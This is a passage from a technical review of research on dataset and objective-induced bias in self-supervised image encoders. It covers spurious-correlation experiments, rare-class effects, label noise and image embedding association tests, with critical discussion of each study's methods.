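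The choice of SSL method mattered even more in this experiment. At 95%, accuracy ranged from 21.2% for SimSiam to 52.8% for DINO, which, like BYOL, uses a slowly changing copy of the network. SimCLR did no better than SimSiam on Waterbirds, with 43.8% accuracy in the worst group, so SimSiam, the method Hamidieh and colleagues chose, does not appear to be unusually fragile. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also reports a large gap for SimCLR under a spurious correlation, with 76.2% accuracy overall and 19.2% in the worst group.

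### Why balanced data may not repair the encoder

In supervised learning, engineers can often repair a biased model with little compute by keeping the encoder and replacing the last layer with one trained on balanced data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines a family of these two-stage methods. A network trained to classify birds can lower its loss on an image of a waterbird over land only by encoding something about the bird, so the encoder often contains the species even when the last layer relies on the background. The new layer only has to weight the encoder's features differently.

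An SSL encoder has no such pressure to encode the species, and a probe cannot recover information the encoder has dropped. Although the probes in the table used balanced data, the supervised encoders still beat the SSL encoders in the worst group by 4 to 41 points on four of the five datasets. Part of that gap exists because the SSL encoders were weaker in general. On MetaShift, for example, the SSL encoder averaged only 55.8% at telling cats from dogs. The supervised encoders also had an advantage because they were trained on labels for the task being tested.

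Retraining the last layer depends on the encoder having already learned the relevant feature, which labels make more likely but don't guarantee. On Waterbirds, the supervised encoder reached 67.9% on average but only 41.1% in the worst group, below the SSL encoder.

Another option is to balance the groups before pretraining. Hamidieh and colleagues tried matching the mix of groups in the validation data, discarding images from large groups, and repeating images from small ones. Repeating images raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on Spurious CIFAR-10. On Waterbirds, the three methods changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.0 points.

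The inconsistency fits the four-group example in the theory section, where training favors the background even though all groups are equally large. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of balance, because discarding images also shrinks the dataset and repeating them makes it less varied. Repeating images also lowered average accuracy on Spurious CIFAR-10 from 75.0% to 57.4%, so the encoder became worse overall. The baseline on that dataset is also noisy, with a reported spread of about 9 points in the worst group. The results are good evidence that rebalancing is unreliable in practice, but weaker evidence that balance itself has no value.

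### Attempts to train against the spurious feature

Hamidieh and colleagues propose LateTVG, a remedy that changes the encoder instead of the pictures. One version of a picture passes through the normal encoder, and a second version passes through a copy in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero. Training makes the two outputs similar. The idea is that easy, spurious features sit in the late layers, and that pruning degrades the copy's representations of rare examples first, which increases their share of the loss.

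With the best pruning setting for each dataset, they report gains on all five, including a rise from 42.3% to 79.6% in accuracy on MetaShift's worst group. The 79.6% and the average accuracy of 70.1% printed beside it cannot come from the same model, because average accuracy cannot be lower than accuracy on the worst group. Their means over the five best settings are safer to use. On those means, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.3% to 60.3% on MetaShift, from 43.4% to 54.6% on Spurious CIFAR-10, from 77.5% to 81.8% on CelebA and from 48.3% to 51.9% on Waterbirds. It fell from 80.7% to 77.2% on Coloured MNIST.

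The pairwise test suggests that the gain on Waterbirds was small because the encoder lost some background information without learning much more about the birds. LateTVG raised the error in telling backgrounds apart from 9.4% to 13.5%, but lowered the error in telling species apart only from 44.9% to 44.6%. LateTVG needs no group labels during pretraining, but choosing the pruning setting by worst-group accuracy requires them.

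Zhu and colleagues instead change how often the encoder is trained on each picture. During training they track how similar the embeddings of a picture's two versions are, and sample the picture more often if the encoder is slow to match them. The slow pictures tend to be the ones that break the correlation, so this works as a rough substitute for group labels. It raised SimCLR's accuracy on the noisy CIFAR-10 from 44.1% to 48.0% at a correlation of 95%, but only from 23.0% to 24.2% at 99.5%. On CelebA, recall for blond men rose from 37.2% to 38.9%. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* argues that such reweighting cannot ensure reliable features, because spurious correlations cannot be fully observed.

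If engineers know the spurious feature in advance, they can target it directly in training. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes generating variants of each picture with random backgrounds and training the encoder to match them. A second stage uses labels and GroupDRO, an algorithm that focuses training on the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5% with the SSL stage and 89.6% without it. SSL therefore added 2.9 points to a system that also used generated images, species labels and group labels.

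### One class cut to 1%

Maity and colleagues changed the size of a group without adding a spurious feature. They removed 99% of the images of one CIFAR-10 class, trained SimCLR on the rest, and compared the encoder with one trained on the full set. To see whether the rare class had moved towards another class, they divided the average cosine distance between the two classes in the encoder trained on the reduced set by the same distance in the encoder trained on the full set. A ratio below 1 means the classes are closer together in the encoder trained on the reduced set.

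The rare class moved towards a class it resembled, as in the simulated graphs. When automobiles were rare, the distance between automobiles and trucks shrank by 22%, a ratio of 0.78. The ratio was 0.83 when trucks were rare instead. Deer moved towards horses (0.85) and aeroplanes towards ships (0.89). The ratios varied by about 0.01 over ten repetitions, and SimSiam gave similar results.

To find out how much this matters for classification, they used *mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Here, the cause is the shortage of automobile pictures and the intermediate step is the embedding. A shortage can do harm twice, once when the encoder trains and again when a linear probe trains on labelled examples. Let $p_{ab}$ be the rate at which the final classifier calls automobiles trucks, where $a$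 is 1 if the probe's data lack automobiles and $b$ is 1 if the encoder's data do. Then

$$p_{11}-p_{00} = (p_{11}-p_{01}) + (p_{01}-p_{00}).$$

The left side is the total effect, 0.798. The last bracket compares two probes trained on balanced data, one on each encoder, so it isolates the part of the effect that passes through the embedding. That part was 0.062, about 8% of the total. Most of the confusion between automobiles and trucks therefore appeared only when the probe's own training data lacked automobiles.

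The 8% figure may understate the role of the embedding. If a skewed encoder makes a skewed probe worse, the extra error falls in the first bracket. Separating out that error would require $p_{10}$, from a skewed probe on a balanced encoder, but the design does not include that classifier. The part through the embedding was also larger with SimSiam, at 0.145.

Errors spread over other classes as well. Even with balanced data for the probe, accuracy on the rare class fell by 7.9 to 15.5 points for the six classes that Maity and colleagues highlight, with the largest drop for deer. They also tried boosted contrastive learning, a method intended to help rare groups without group labels. With this method, the ratio between automobiles and trucks rose from 0.78 to 0.83, but the embedding still lowered accuracy on automobiles by 5.3 points.

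Their other experiment used an existing imbalance. BiasBios contains about 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations, many of which are mostly male or mostly female. Maity and colleagues trained the language model BERT further on these texts with SimCSE, a contrastive method that creates two versions of a text by randomly switching off parts of the network. In the model's representations, they then divided the distance between female attorneys and female paralegals by the distance between female and male attorneys. The ratio was 0.94, so female attorneys were closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys. The same ratio was 0.95 for female surgeons and dentists, and 0.97 for male nurses and dentists.

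This test does not establish that the shortage of female attorneys caused the result. It had no balanced version of the biographies for comparison, BERT had already learned from other text, and biographies of women share words such as "she" regardless of occupation. The distance also did not predict errors on female attorneys. A classifier trained on the embeddings did not confuse them with paralegals unusually often, perhaps because it used only the features that separate occupations. But it tended to mistake female surgeons for dentists and male surgeons for physicians, although its overall accuracy on surgeons was similar for both genders.

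### Rare classes in supervised and self-supervised training

Maity and colleagues found that SSL harms rare classes, but their experiments don't compare it with supervised training. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2021) compares the two by training encoders on balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the same total number of images. In the most skewed ImageNet version, the rarest class had 1/400 as many images as the most common one. Imbalance lowered accuracy less for SSL encoders than for supervised ones at every dataset size and degree of skew tested. With enough data, supervised encoders still scored higher in absolute terms on the original dataset, but SSL encoders did better after fine-tuning on other datasets.

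Liu and colleagues attribute this to the features each method learns from common classes. A supervised encoder need not learn a feature that doesn't help separate those classes, even if the rare classes depend on it. To test this, they joined halves of CIFAR-10 pictures. In five common classes, the left half determined the label and the right half came from a random picture. In five rare classes, with ten pictures each, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. After pretraining, they fitted a probe on 25,000 labelled pictures of the rare classes. The SSL encoder reached 70.1% accuracy and the supervised one 44.3%, not far above the 36.5% of an encoder trained on the rare pictures alone.

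In this experiment, the right halves of the images are irrelevant to the common labels but vary freely, and training left out the random flips that would have mixed up the two sides. An SSL encoder could therefore learn features from the right halves. But an encoder can learn more than the labels require and still miss a feature that its augmentations hide, such as the species in Waterbirds.

Liu and colleagues also measure accuracy averaged over all classes, not the movement of one class towards another. A loss of 8 to 16 points on one class out of ten would lower their figure by only 0.8 to 1.6 points. The common classes also have more pictures in a skewed set than in a balanced set of the same size, so gains on those classes can offset losses on others. Their finding that skewed data harms SSL less than supervised learning is therefore compatible with Maity and colleagues' finding that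 SSL still pulls a rare class towards its neighbour.

The advantage of self-supervised learning depends on the kind of distortion. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compares contrastive and supervised encoders trained on corrupted data. The contrastive encoders lost less accuracy when the classes were imbalanced or when generated pictures replaced real ones. They lost more when every picture had the same brightness change or the same rearrangement of its patches. Cropping seems to be part of the reason, because a crop of a rearranged picture contains pieces from unrelated places. Applying the rearrangement after the crop restored much of the lost accuracy.

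Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, give a mathematical reason for such a difference. They model each input as a useful signal plus irrelevant noise in separate directions. For linear models with unlimited data, they prove that supervised learning ignores the noise whatever the augmentations. SSL does so only if the augmentations vary the noise strongly enough, and more data cannot make up for augmentations that don't. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, the SSL method VICReg separated the classes much less clearly than on clean pictures, while supervised features were less affected. Adding mild fog as an augmentation improved VICReg's embeddings.

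Van Assel and colleagues also found that DINO and BYOL coped better with severe corruption than a masked autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the noise too. Assran and colleagues found that skewed batches affected the masked autoencoder least of the methods they tested. The best pretext task therefore depends on whether the dataset's main defect is an uneven mix of classes or strong irrelevant detail in the images.

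### Shortcuts tied to labels, and errors in the labels

A shortcut that correlates with the label should affect a supervised model most. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, added symbols to chest X-rays, using a different symbol for each of five conditions. They marked 90% of the training images, and in 90% of those the symbols matched the patient's conditions. One network learned from the condition labels. The other, a CLIP-style model, learned to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, which this report calls weak supervision, although the paper's title calls it self-supervision.

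They then fine-tuned both image encoders on a small set of unmarked X-rays and tested them on images where the symbol appeared only on patients without the condition. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The supervised model scored 0.012, so it almost always followed the symbol, while the CLIP-style model scored 0.648. On unmarked images, the two were nearly equal, at 0.814 and 0.804.

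Much of the difference between the models appeared during fine-tuning. Before it, the CLIP-style model scored only 0.165 on the same test, so it had learned the shortcut too. Palepu and Beam conclude that such models forget shortcuts faster. However, the CLIP-style encoder received a new output layer for fine-tuning, while the supervised network kept the output layer it had trained on the symbols. Fine-tuning on unmarked images does little to remove a network's reliance on a symbol that never appears in them. The comparison would have been fairer if the supervised network had also received a new output layer.

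Other experiments isolate label bias by corrupting the labels. Wrong labels cannot affect SSL pretraining, so these studies test how well a classifier learns from them afterwards. *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (2021) examines supervised methods designed to tolerate label errors. Their performance dropped sharply when many labels were wrong, but they worked well when they started from a contrastively trained encoder. The paper concludes that performance had dropped because the methods had to learn a representation from too few correctly labelled images.

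*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022) gives a proof based on the augmentation graph. Contrastive embeddings vary mostly along a few strong directions, which correspond to subclasses and line up with the correct labels. A linear probe fits these directions first. Random label errors don't line up with them, so the probe can learn the correct pattern before it starts to memorise the errors.

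Using labels to choose the contrastive pairs removes this protection. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) notes that supervised contrastive learning clearly outperforms unsupervised contrastive learning on clean labels but is vulnerable to label noise, because a wrong label trains the encoder to give similar representations to images from different classes. Fine-tuning also exposes an SSL encoder to wrong labels, and *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning is necessary for good results.

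These results apply to label noise, which researchers usually create by flipping labels at random or between particular classes. Label bias against a social group could behave differently. Suppose annotators often label female doctors "nurse", and the encoder has a strong direction that separates female doctors from male ones. A probe can then learn the errors as easily as the correct labels, because the errors follow that direction. The property that protects against random mistakes would not help, and an encoder that represents gender clearly might make the biased pattern easier to fit. Testing this would require flipping labels within one group only and comparing the two kinds of pretraining.

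### From small datasets to web-scale ones

Training encoders on data with a planted bias can show that the bias causes an effect, but the effect may differ in size in models trained on hundreds of millions of images. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are small for SSL, and that they could not run the same test on large datasets because nobody has annotated the spurious features in them. They also tested encoders that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained SimSiam encoder reached 79.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 48.3% for the one trained from scratch and 84.3% for a supervised ImageNet encoder. SimSiam therefore does not always lose nearly all information about the species.

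ImageNet is a favourable case because it contains many pictures of birds, usually in the middle of the frame. Its labels name kinds of birds but not hair colours, and the ranking changed accordingly on CelebA. There, SimSiam reached 84.4% in the worst group and the supervised encoder reached 79.4%. Neither number can be used to predict what happens to a feature that is rare, small or usually off-centre in uncurated web images.

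Planted biases also tend to be extreme. Palepu and Beam say that their symbols probably track the labels more closely than real shortcuts do, and Zhu and colleagues studied correlations of 95% and above. In web data, many weaker correlations overlap, and an encoder may respond to their combination in ways that planting a single feature would not reveal.

Small experiments also make it hard to separate the effect of a group's share of the data from the effect of its absolute size. Cutting a CIFAR-10 class to 1% of its images leaves 50, too few to learn much from under any method, whereas a group that made up 0.1% of the 1.689 billion images used to train DINOv3 would have about 1.7 million. If the encoder represents rare groups poorly because it has seen too few examples, the problem should shrink at that scale. But it could persist however many images are collected if the cause is that large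 groups dominate the loss, as in the graph model of Maity and colleagues. An experiment could test which explanation holds by enlarging the whole dataset while keeping a group's share constant, and tracking that group's distance from its neighbours.

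## Association tests: do embeddings link social groups with stereotypes?

An association test needs only the finished encoder and a few dozen pictures. It therefore suits released models, for which researchers often have no record of which group each training image belongs to and retraining may be too expensive. The test can measure, for instance, whether embeddings of men lie closer to embeddings of offices than embeddings of women do. Such a link could count as a representation harm.

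### From reaction times to embeddings

The method comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychology test that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the IAT, people sort words or pictures as quickly as they can. They are much faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than the other way round. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly a person associates the paired ideas.

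*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) applied the idea to word embeddings. Its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with the similarity between embeddings. The paper used GloVe, which computes a word's embedding from the words that occur near it in web text, so no annotator took part.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first version of the work, reports that flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did, with an effect size of 1.50 (1.35 in the IAT, with 32 people). Names typical of European Americans also lay closer to pleasant words than names typical of African Americans, with an effect size of 1.41 (1.17 in the IAT). The same held for names from a field experiment in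 which employers received nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. In that experiment, candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview.

The human and machine effect sizes measure different things, although they look alike. The human effect size depends on how much people differ, whereas GloVe's depends on how much the words differ, because GloVe is a single set of embeddings. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare testing GloVe to knowing the average association of everyone who wrote the text, but not how much the writers differed.

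*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) lists ten WEAT tests and extends them to other languages. Steed and Caliskan extended the method to pictures in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020) and called it the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). When an IAT already used pictures, they mostly reused those. Otherwise they searched Google Images for the words in the test, such as "father" or "office", and preferred results with a plain background. To represent pleasantness and unpleasantness, they used about five pictures for each of 11 pleasant words, such as "sunset", and 11 unpleasant words, such as "morgue".

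### How the score is calculated

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the embeddings of pictures of two groups, such as men and women, and let $A$ and $B$ be the embeddings of pictures of two attributes, such as career and family. For any picture $w$, the *differential association* is

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

It is positive if $w$ lies closer to the career pictures than to the family pictures. The effect size compares the two groups:

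$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}.$$

A positive $d$ means that men lie relatively closer to career and women to family. If the groups are the same size, $d$ cannot exceed 2, because the gap between the group means alone gives the pooled scores a standard deviation of half that gap, and any variation within the groups increases it.

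To find out whether chance could produce such a gap, the test redistributes the pictures in $X$ and $Y$ between two groups of the same size. Writing $s(X,Y,A,B)$ for the sum of the scores in $X$ minus the sum in $Y$, the p-value is the share of these splits that do at least as well as the real one:

$$p=\Pr\big[s(X_i,Y_i,A,B)\ge s(X,Y,A,B)\big].$$

Suppose each group has two pictures, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1 in $X$ and −0.1 and −0.3 in $Y$. The means are 0.2 and −0.2, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.224, so $d = 0.4/0.224 = 1.79$. (Dividing by three instead of four in the standard deviation would give 1.55.) This is close to the maximum, but there are only six ways to split four pictures into two pairs. The real split gives the largest difference in means, so $p$ is 1/6, the smallest value possible with this few pictures. This calculation counts ties, as Sirotkin and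 colleagues do. Steed and Caliskan print a strict inequality, which would make $p$ zero here.

With four pictures per group there are 70 splits, so $p$ cannot fall below 0.014. With 40 per group this limit no longer matters.

The p-value is the share of splits with a stronger association in the expected direction than the one observed. A strong reversed association, with women closer to career, therefore gives a $p$ near 1, and anyone who counts only small p-values would mistake it for no bias. The test also keeps the attribute pictures and the network fixed, so a small $p$ does not show whether other pictures of offices, or a second training run, would give the same result.

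### Two image models trained without labels

Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet without its labels. One was SimCLRv2, a larger version of the contrastive method SimCLR. The other was iGPT, which treats a 32 × 32 pixel image as a sequence and learns to predict the next pixel, as a language model predicts the next word. The table gives 8 of their 15 comparisons with human IATs. A positive $d$ means that the model associates the first group with the first attribute.

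| Groups | Attributes | Pictures per group | iGPT: d (p) | SimCLRv2: d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Men, women | Career, family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Men, women | Science, liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| Other people, Arab-Muslims | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (<0.01) |
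| White, Black people | Tools, weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
| Light, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| Thin, fat people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| European, African Americans | Pleasant, unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

At least one model showed the human association in 8 of the 15 tests. Across both models, 10 of the 30 results had a $p$ below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about 1.5. Only two associations, men with career and Arab-Muslims with unpleasantness, met that threshold in both models.

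Steed and Caliskan attribute the associations to how web images portray people. They cite an earlier finding that OpenImages, another collection from Flickr, shows women more often in homes and hotels and men more often on construction and industrial sites. Such a pattern would be a dataset bias. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring these patterns in ImageNet or retraining a model on altered images.

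Flowers and insects served as a baseline, because nearly everyone prefers flowers and a valid test should reproduce that. But the pleasant words include "flower" and the unpleasant ones include "roach". About one in eleven of the pleasant pictures therefore shows a flower, and as many of the unpleasant ones show a cockroach. A network that merely recognises flowers would do well here without having learned anything about pleasantness. (The pleasant words also include "butterfly", which pulls a little the other way.)

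They also checked for false positives by shuffling the flower and insect pictures among all four sets 1,000 times. Of the shuffled tests, 1.2% had a $p$ below 0.01, close to the 1% expected by chance. But shuffling also spreads any difference in brightness or background evenly over the sets, so this check cannot show whether such a difference caused the original result.

Further tests combined race and gender, using new photographs of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In iGPT, white women were closer to pleasant pictures than Black men were, with an effect size of 1.46. The text describes the difference between white and Black women as insignificant, but the results table gives an effect size of 1.51 and a $p$ below 0.001, so the table does not support the claim that racial bias was greater among men. Black men were closer to career than white men were (0.89), contrary to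 the usual stereotype.

### Eleven pretext tasks on one architecture

To test whether the pretext task matters, Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 association tests on 11 SSL models, all ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Some models were trained on older pretext tasks, such as predicting an image's rotation, predicting where one patch lies relative to another, or reassembling a shuffled image. Others used clustering or contrastive learning. Sirotkin and colleagues count BYOL, a non-contrastive method, as contrastive because it matches two views.

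In the final embeddings, the contrastive models showed between 8 and 12 associations with $p < 0.01$, while the clustering method ODC showed 2 and rotation prediction showed none. The main exception among the non-contrastive models was the one that predicts the relative position of patches, which had one of the highest counts. Two of the contrastive models, BYOL and MoCo, showed more associations than a ResNet-50 trained with labels, so removing the labels did not reliably reduce the number of associations.

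Sirotkin and colleagues tested the difference between types by comparing five contrastive models with five non-contrastive models, then reshuffling which models counted as contrastive. The test gave $p = 0.045$, which is weak support from ten models. The models also differed in training length, from 70 to 440 passes through the data, and in batch size, from 256 to 4,096 images.

Sirotkin and colleagues conclude that the number of associations depends on the type of model, not its accuracy. Type and accuracy are hard to separate in their sample, because the five contrastive models scored between 56.6% and 71.6% on ImageNet and the five others between 48.6% and 57.7%. A more accurate model might show more associations because it recognises more of what a test picture contains, including clothes and surroundings. But the patch-position model reached only 49.3% accuracy and still had many associations,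 so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

The rotation model's embeddings still differed by group, despite its count of zero. Images of old people were closer to pleasant pictures than images of young people were, with an effect size of −1.45. The count leaves out this association because it is the reverse of the one in the human test.

### What an untrained network shows

Sirotkin and colleagues ran the same tests on untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights, which could not have learned a stereotype. The final embeddings still showed nine associations with $p < 0.01$, which is within the range of the contrastive models.

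Random filters still respond to brightness, colour and texture. Pictures of beaches and sunrises tend to be brighter than those of morgues and prisons, and photographs of people with light skin are brighter than those of people with dark skin. A network that responds only to brightness would therefore place photographs of light-skinned people nearer to the pleasant pictures.

To test this explanation, Sirotkin and colleagues randomly rearranged the pixels in the pictures of the groups, which destroys every face and object but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values. Of 13 associations in the untrained network, 11 remained. One of these linked Abraham Lincoln with pleasantness more strongly than it linked Donald Trump with pleasantness, and its $p$-value fell from 0.05 to 0.004 after scrambling.

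The two associations that disappeared both concerned career and family. For these, the random filters responded to something in the arrangement of the pixels, such as a texture or the layout of a portrait, rather than to brightness or colour.

The untrained network is a baseline for the trained ones. The table compares effect sizes in the final embeddings. The career test here uses equal numbers of white and Black people.

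| Groups and attributes | Untrained | Rotation | SimCLR | BYOL | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasant, unpleasant | −0.54 | 0.45 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.73 |
| Men, women: career, family | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| White, Black people: pleasant, unpleasant | 0.95 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.83 | −0.49 |
| Thin, fat people: pleasant, unpleasant | 1.88 | −0.43 | −0.31 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
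| Light, dark skin: pleasant, unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | −0.70 | −0.73 |

The link between flowers and pleasantness appeared only after training. The link between men and career was much stronger in the two view-matching models and the supervised model than in the untrained network. But for race, weight and skin tone, the untrained network had the highest score in the table. It scored 0.95 for race on the same photographs, so SimCLR's 0.45 is not evidence that SimCLR learned this link from ImageNet.

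Subtracting the baseline would not separate the brightness effect from a learned association either, because training changes what an encoder responds to. SimCLR learns to ignore changes in colour, so its result of 0.45 could come from what remains of the brightness effect or from a learned association that replaced it. A better test would use pictures matched for brightness.

Features other than brightness can also stand in for a group. If the photographs of men in the career test show more suits than those of women, an encoder that recognises suits will place men nearer to offices, even if it was trained on images in which both sexes wear suits equally often. Steed and Caliskan tried to limit such effects by preferring pictures with plain backgrounds, but the pictures still show clothes. They acknowledge that a positive result shows an association only between the particular sets of pictures,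 and that it extends to the concepts only if the pictures represent them well.

### The same images can produce opposite associations

In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023) tested vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, instead of ResNets. They compared three models they call discriminative, trained to match views of an image (DINO, MoCo and MSN), with three they call generative, trained to predict missing parts (MAE and BEiT) or subsequent parts (iGPT). The discriminative models had fewer significant associations on average at every threshold tried.

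They also looked at the direction of each association, which Sirotkin and colleagues' counts omit, and found that models trained on the same images can have opposite associations. On the skin-tone test, MAE placed light-skinned people closer to pleasant pictures ($d$ = 0.96), while MSN placed dark-skinned people closer to them (−1.09). European Americans scored higher than Native Americans in DINO (0.84) and lower in MAE (−1.15). If the associations came only from patterns in the training images, the signs should agree.

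Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the training objective affects both the size and the direction of social bias, which this report would call objective-induced bias. But their results also include reversals between two versions of DINO that share an objective and differ in the size of the patches they divide pictures into. The score for linking white people with tools rather than modern weapons was −0.77 with the larger patches and 0.41 with the smaller ones. On the test that pairs European and Asian Americans with "American" and "foreign", the scores were −0.86 and 0.32, respectively. Both tests use six pictures per group, so the small samples may also explain some of the disagreement between objectives.

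All six models did agree on a few associations, including those between women and family and between Arab-Muslims and unpleasantness. Brinkmann and colleagues take this as a sign that these associations come from the training data, but the agreement could also come from the test pictures, which were the same for every model. The untrained ResNet-50 had an effect size of 0.62 for gender and career on the original test pictures, the same as iGPT in Steed and Caliskan's test. All six models also linked thin people with pleasantness, and the untrained network's effect on that test was among the strongest. An association is better evidence of learning when it appears in trained models but not in untrained ones.

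### Changing the training images

The most direct way to test whether an association comes from the data is to change the data, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for gender. They generated a caption for each ImageNet picture, swapped words such as "man" and "woman", and used an image generator to repaint the person to match the new caption, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. This produced 159,393 *counterfactual* images, compared with 1.28 million originals. They then trained three existing models for one pass over the new images.

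The effect size for gender and career fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in BEiT, barely changed in MoCo (1.41 to 1.39), and rose from 0.59 to 0.64 in MAE. BEiT also became slightly worse at recognising objects, with a linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling from 87.5% to 84.8%.

Brinkmann and colleagues also trained MoCo and MAE from scratch, with and without the counterfactual images, because a short extra round of training might be too little to undo what a model has learned. MoCo's effect size was 1.04 with the images and 1.25 without them. MAE's was again slightly higher with them, at 0.55 compared with 0.50. MAE's result is hard to interpret because its probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also much lower with the images, at 71.2% compared with 82.9%, so the two encoders differ in more than whether they saw the counterfactual images. The researchers don't report how much effect sizes vary across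 training runs, and a difference of 0.05 could easily be noise.

MoCo's drop of 0.21 is reasonable evidence that the training images contribute to the association, but most of the association remained. The edited pictures made up only about a ninth of the enlarged training set, so much of the original imbalance may have persisted. Part of the score may also reflect clothes or layout in the test pictures rather than gender patterns in ImageNet. Training on a fully balanced set and testing with pictures matched for clothing would help to separate these explanations.

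### Why the two studies rank contrastive methods differently

Sirotkin and colleagues found more associations in contrastive models than in most others, while Brinkmann and colleagues found fewer in models that match views of the same image. The findings are compatible because the studies compared these models with different types of model. Sirotkin and colleagues included no models that reconstruct images, and Brinkmann and colleagues included none that predict rotations or solve jigsaws. View-matching models could therefore have more associations than rotation-prediction models and fewer than masked-prediction models.

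The two studies' groups of view-matching models also differ. Of the three discriminative transformers, only MoCo is contrastive in the sense of pushing different images apart. The studies also used different architectures and took embeddings from different layers. More than half of the 39 tests that Sirotkin and colleagues ran combine race with gender or compare the sexes using racially balanced pictures, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues used only the 15 tests based on human IATs.

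Even a comparison of two models can change with the significance threshold. In Steed and Caliskan's tests, iGPT showed eight of the human associations at $p < 0.1$ and SimCLRv2 showed five, which fits the ranking of Brinkmann and colleagues. At $p < 0.05$, both models showed five.

To explain their ranking, Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss strengthens chance resemblances between pictures of a group and pictures of an attribute. For theirs, Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model which reconstructs pictures must learn the statistical patterns in the data, including who appears in which scenes, while matching views favours basic visual features that social biases influence less. Neither group tested its explanation. Brinkmann and colleagues' explanation also fits poorly with experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues, in which an encoder trained to match views kept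 information about the background but lost information about the bird. An encoder that keeps background information should be able to learn that women appear more often in homes.

To settle the question, researchers would need to train the same architecture on the same dataset, for equally long, with rotation prediction, contrastive learning and masked prediction separately. They would then compare all three trained networks with the untrained network as a baseline.

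### Few pictures, overlapping tests and the choice of layer

A test that uses few pictures can miss a real association. In Steed and Caliskan's results, SimCLRv2 had an effect size of 0.59 on the age test, with a $p$ of 0.16 from six pictures per group. iGPT had a similar effect size, 0.62, on the gender and career test, but with 40 pictures per group its $p$ was below 0.01. Several tests used the original IAT pictures and had fewer than ten per group. Steed and Caliskan rightly do not treat insignificant results from these tests as evidence that the models are unbiased.

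The other problem is that a few unusual pictures can determine the result. With six faces per group, iGPT placed African Americans somewhat closer to pleasant pictures than European Americans (−0.62, not significant). With 40 different photographs per group, it placed white people much closer (1.16, $p$ < 0.001). The link between men and science fell from 0.44 to 0.00 when Steed and Caliskan switched to racially balanced photographs. Neither network had changed between these tests, so the differences come entirely from the pictures.

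Running many tests makes false positives more likely, although chance alone can't explain the largest counts. With 39 tests, about 0.4 false positives would be expected at $p$ below 0.01, far fewer than 12. But the tests are not independent. Twenty of them recombine photographs of the same four groups, with 20 pictures per group, and most tests of pleasantness share one set of attribute pictures. Ten of the 12 associations in the first version of MoCo came from these four groups. If the photographs of white men happened to be unusually bright or formal, several tests would come out positive together, so a count of 12 represents fewer than 12 separate findings.

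Researchers also have to choose which layer of the network to take the embeddings from. Steed and Caliskan used a layer near the middle of iGPT, because linear probes for object recognition work best there. At the final layer, where the model predicts pixels, the effect size for associating white people with tools and Black people with weapons was −1.64, compared with 0.86 at the middle layer. For associating thin people with pleasantness, it was −0.84, compared with 1.67.

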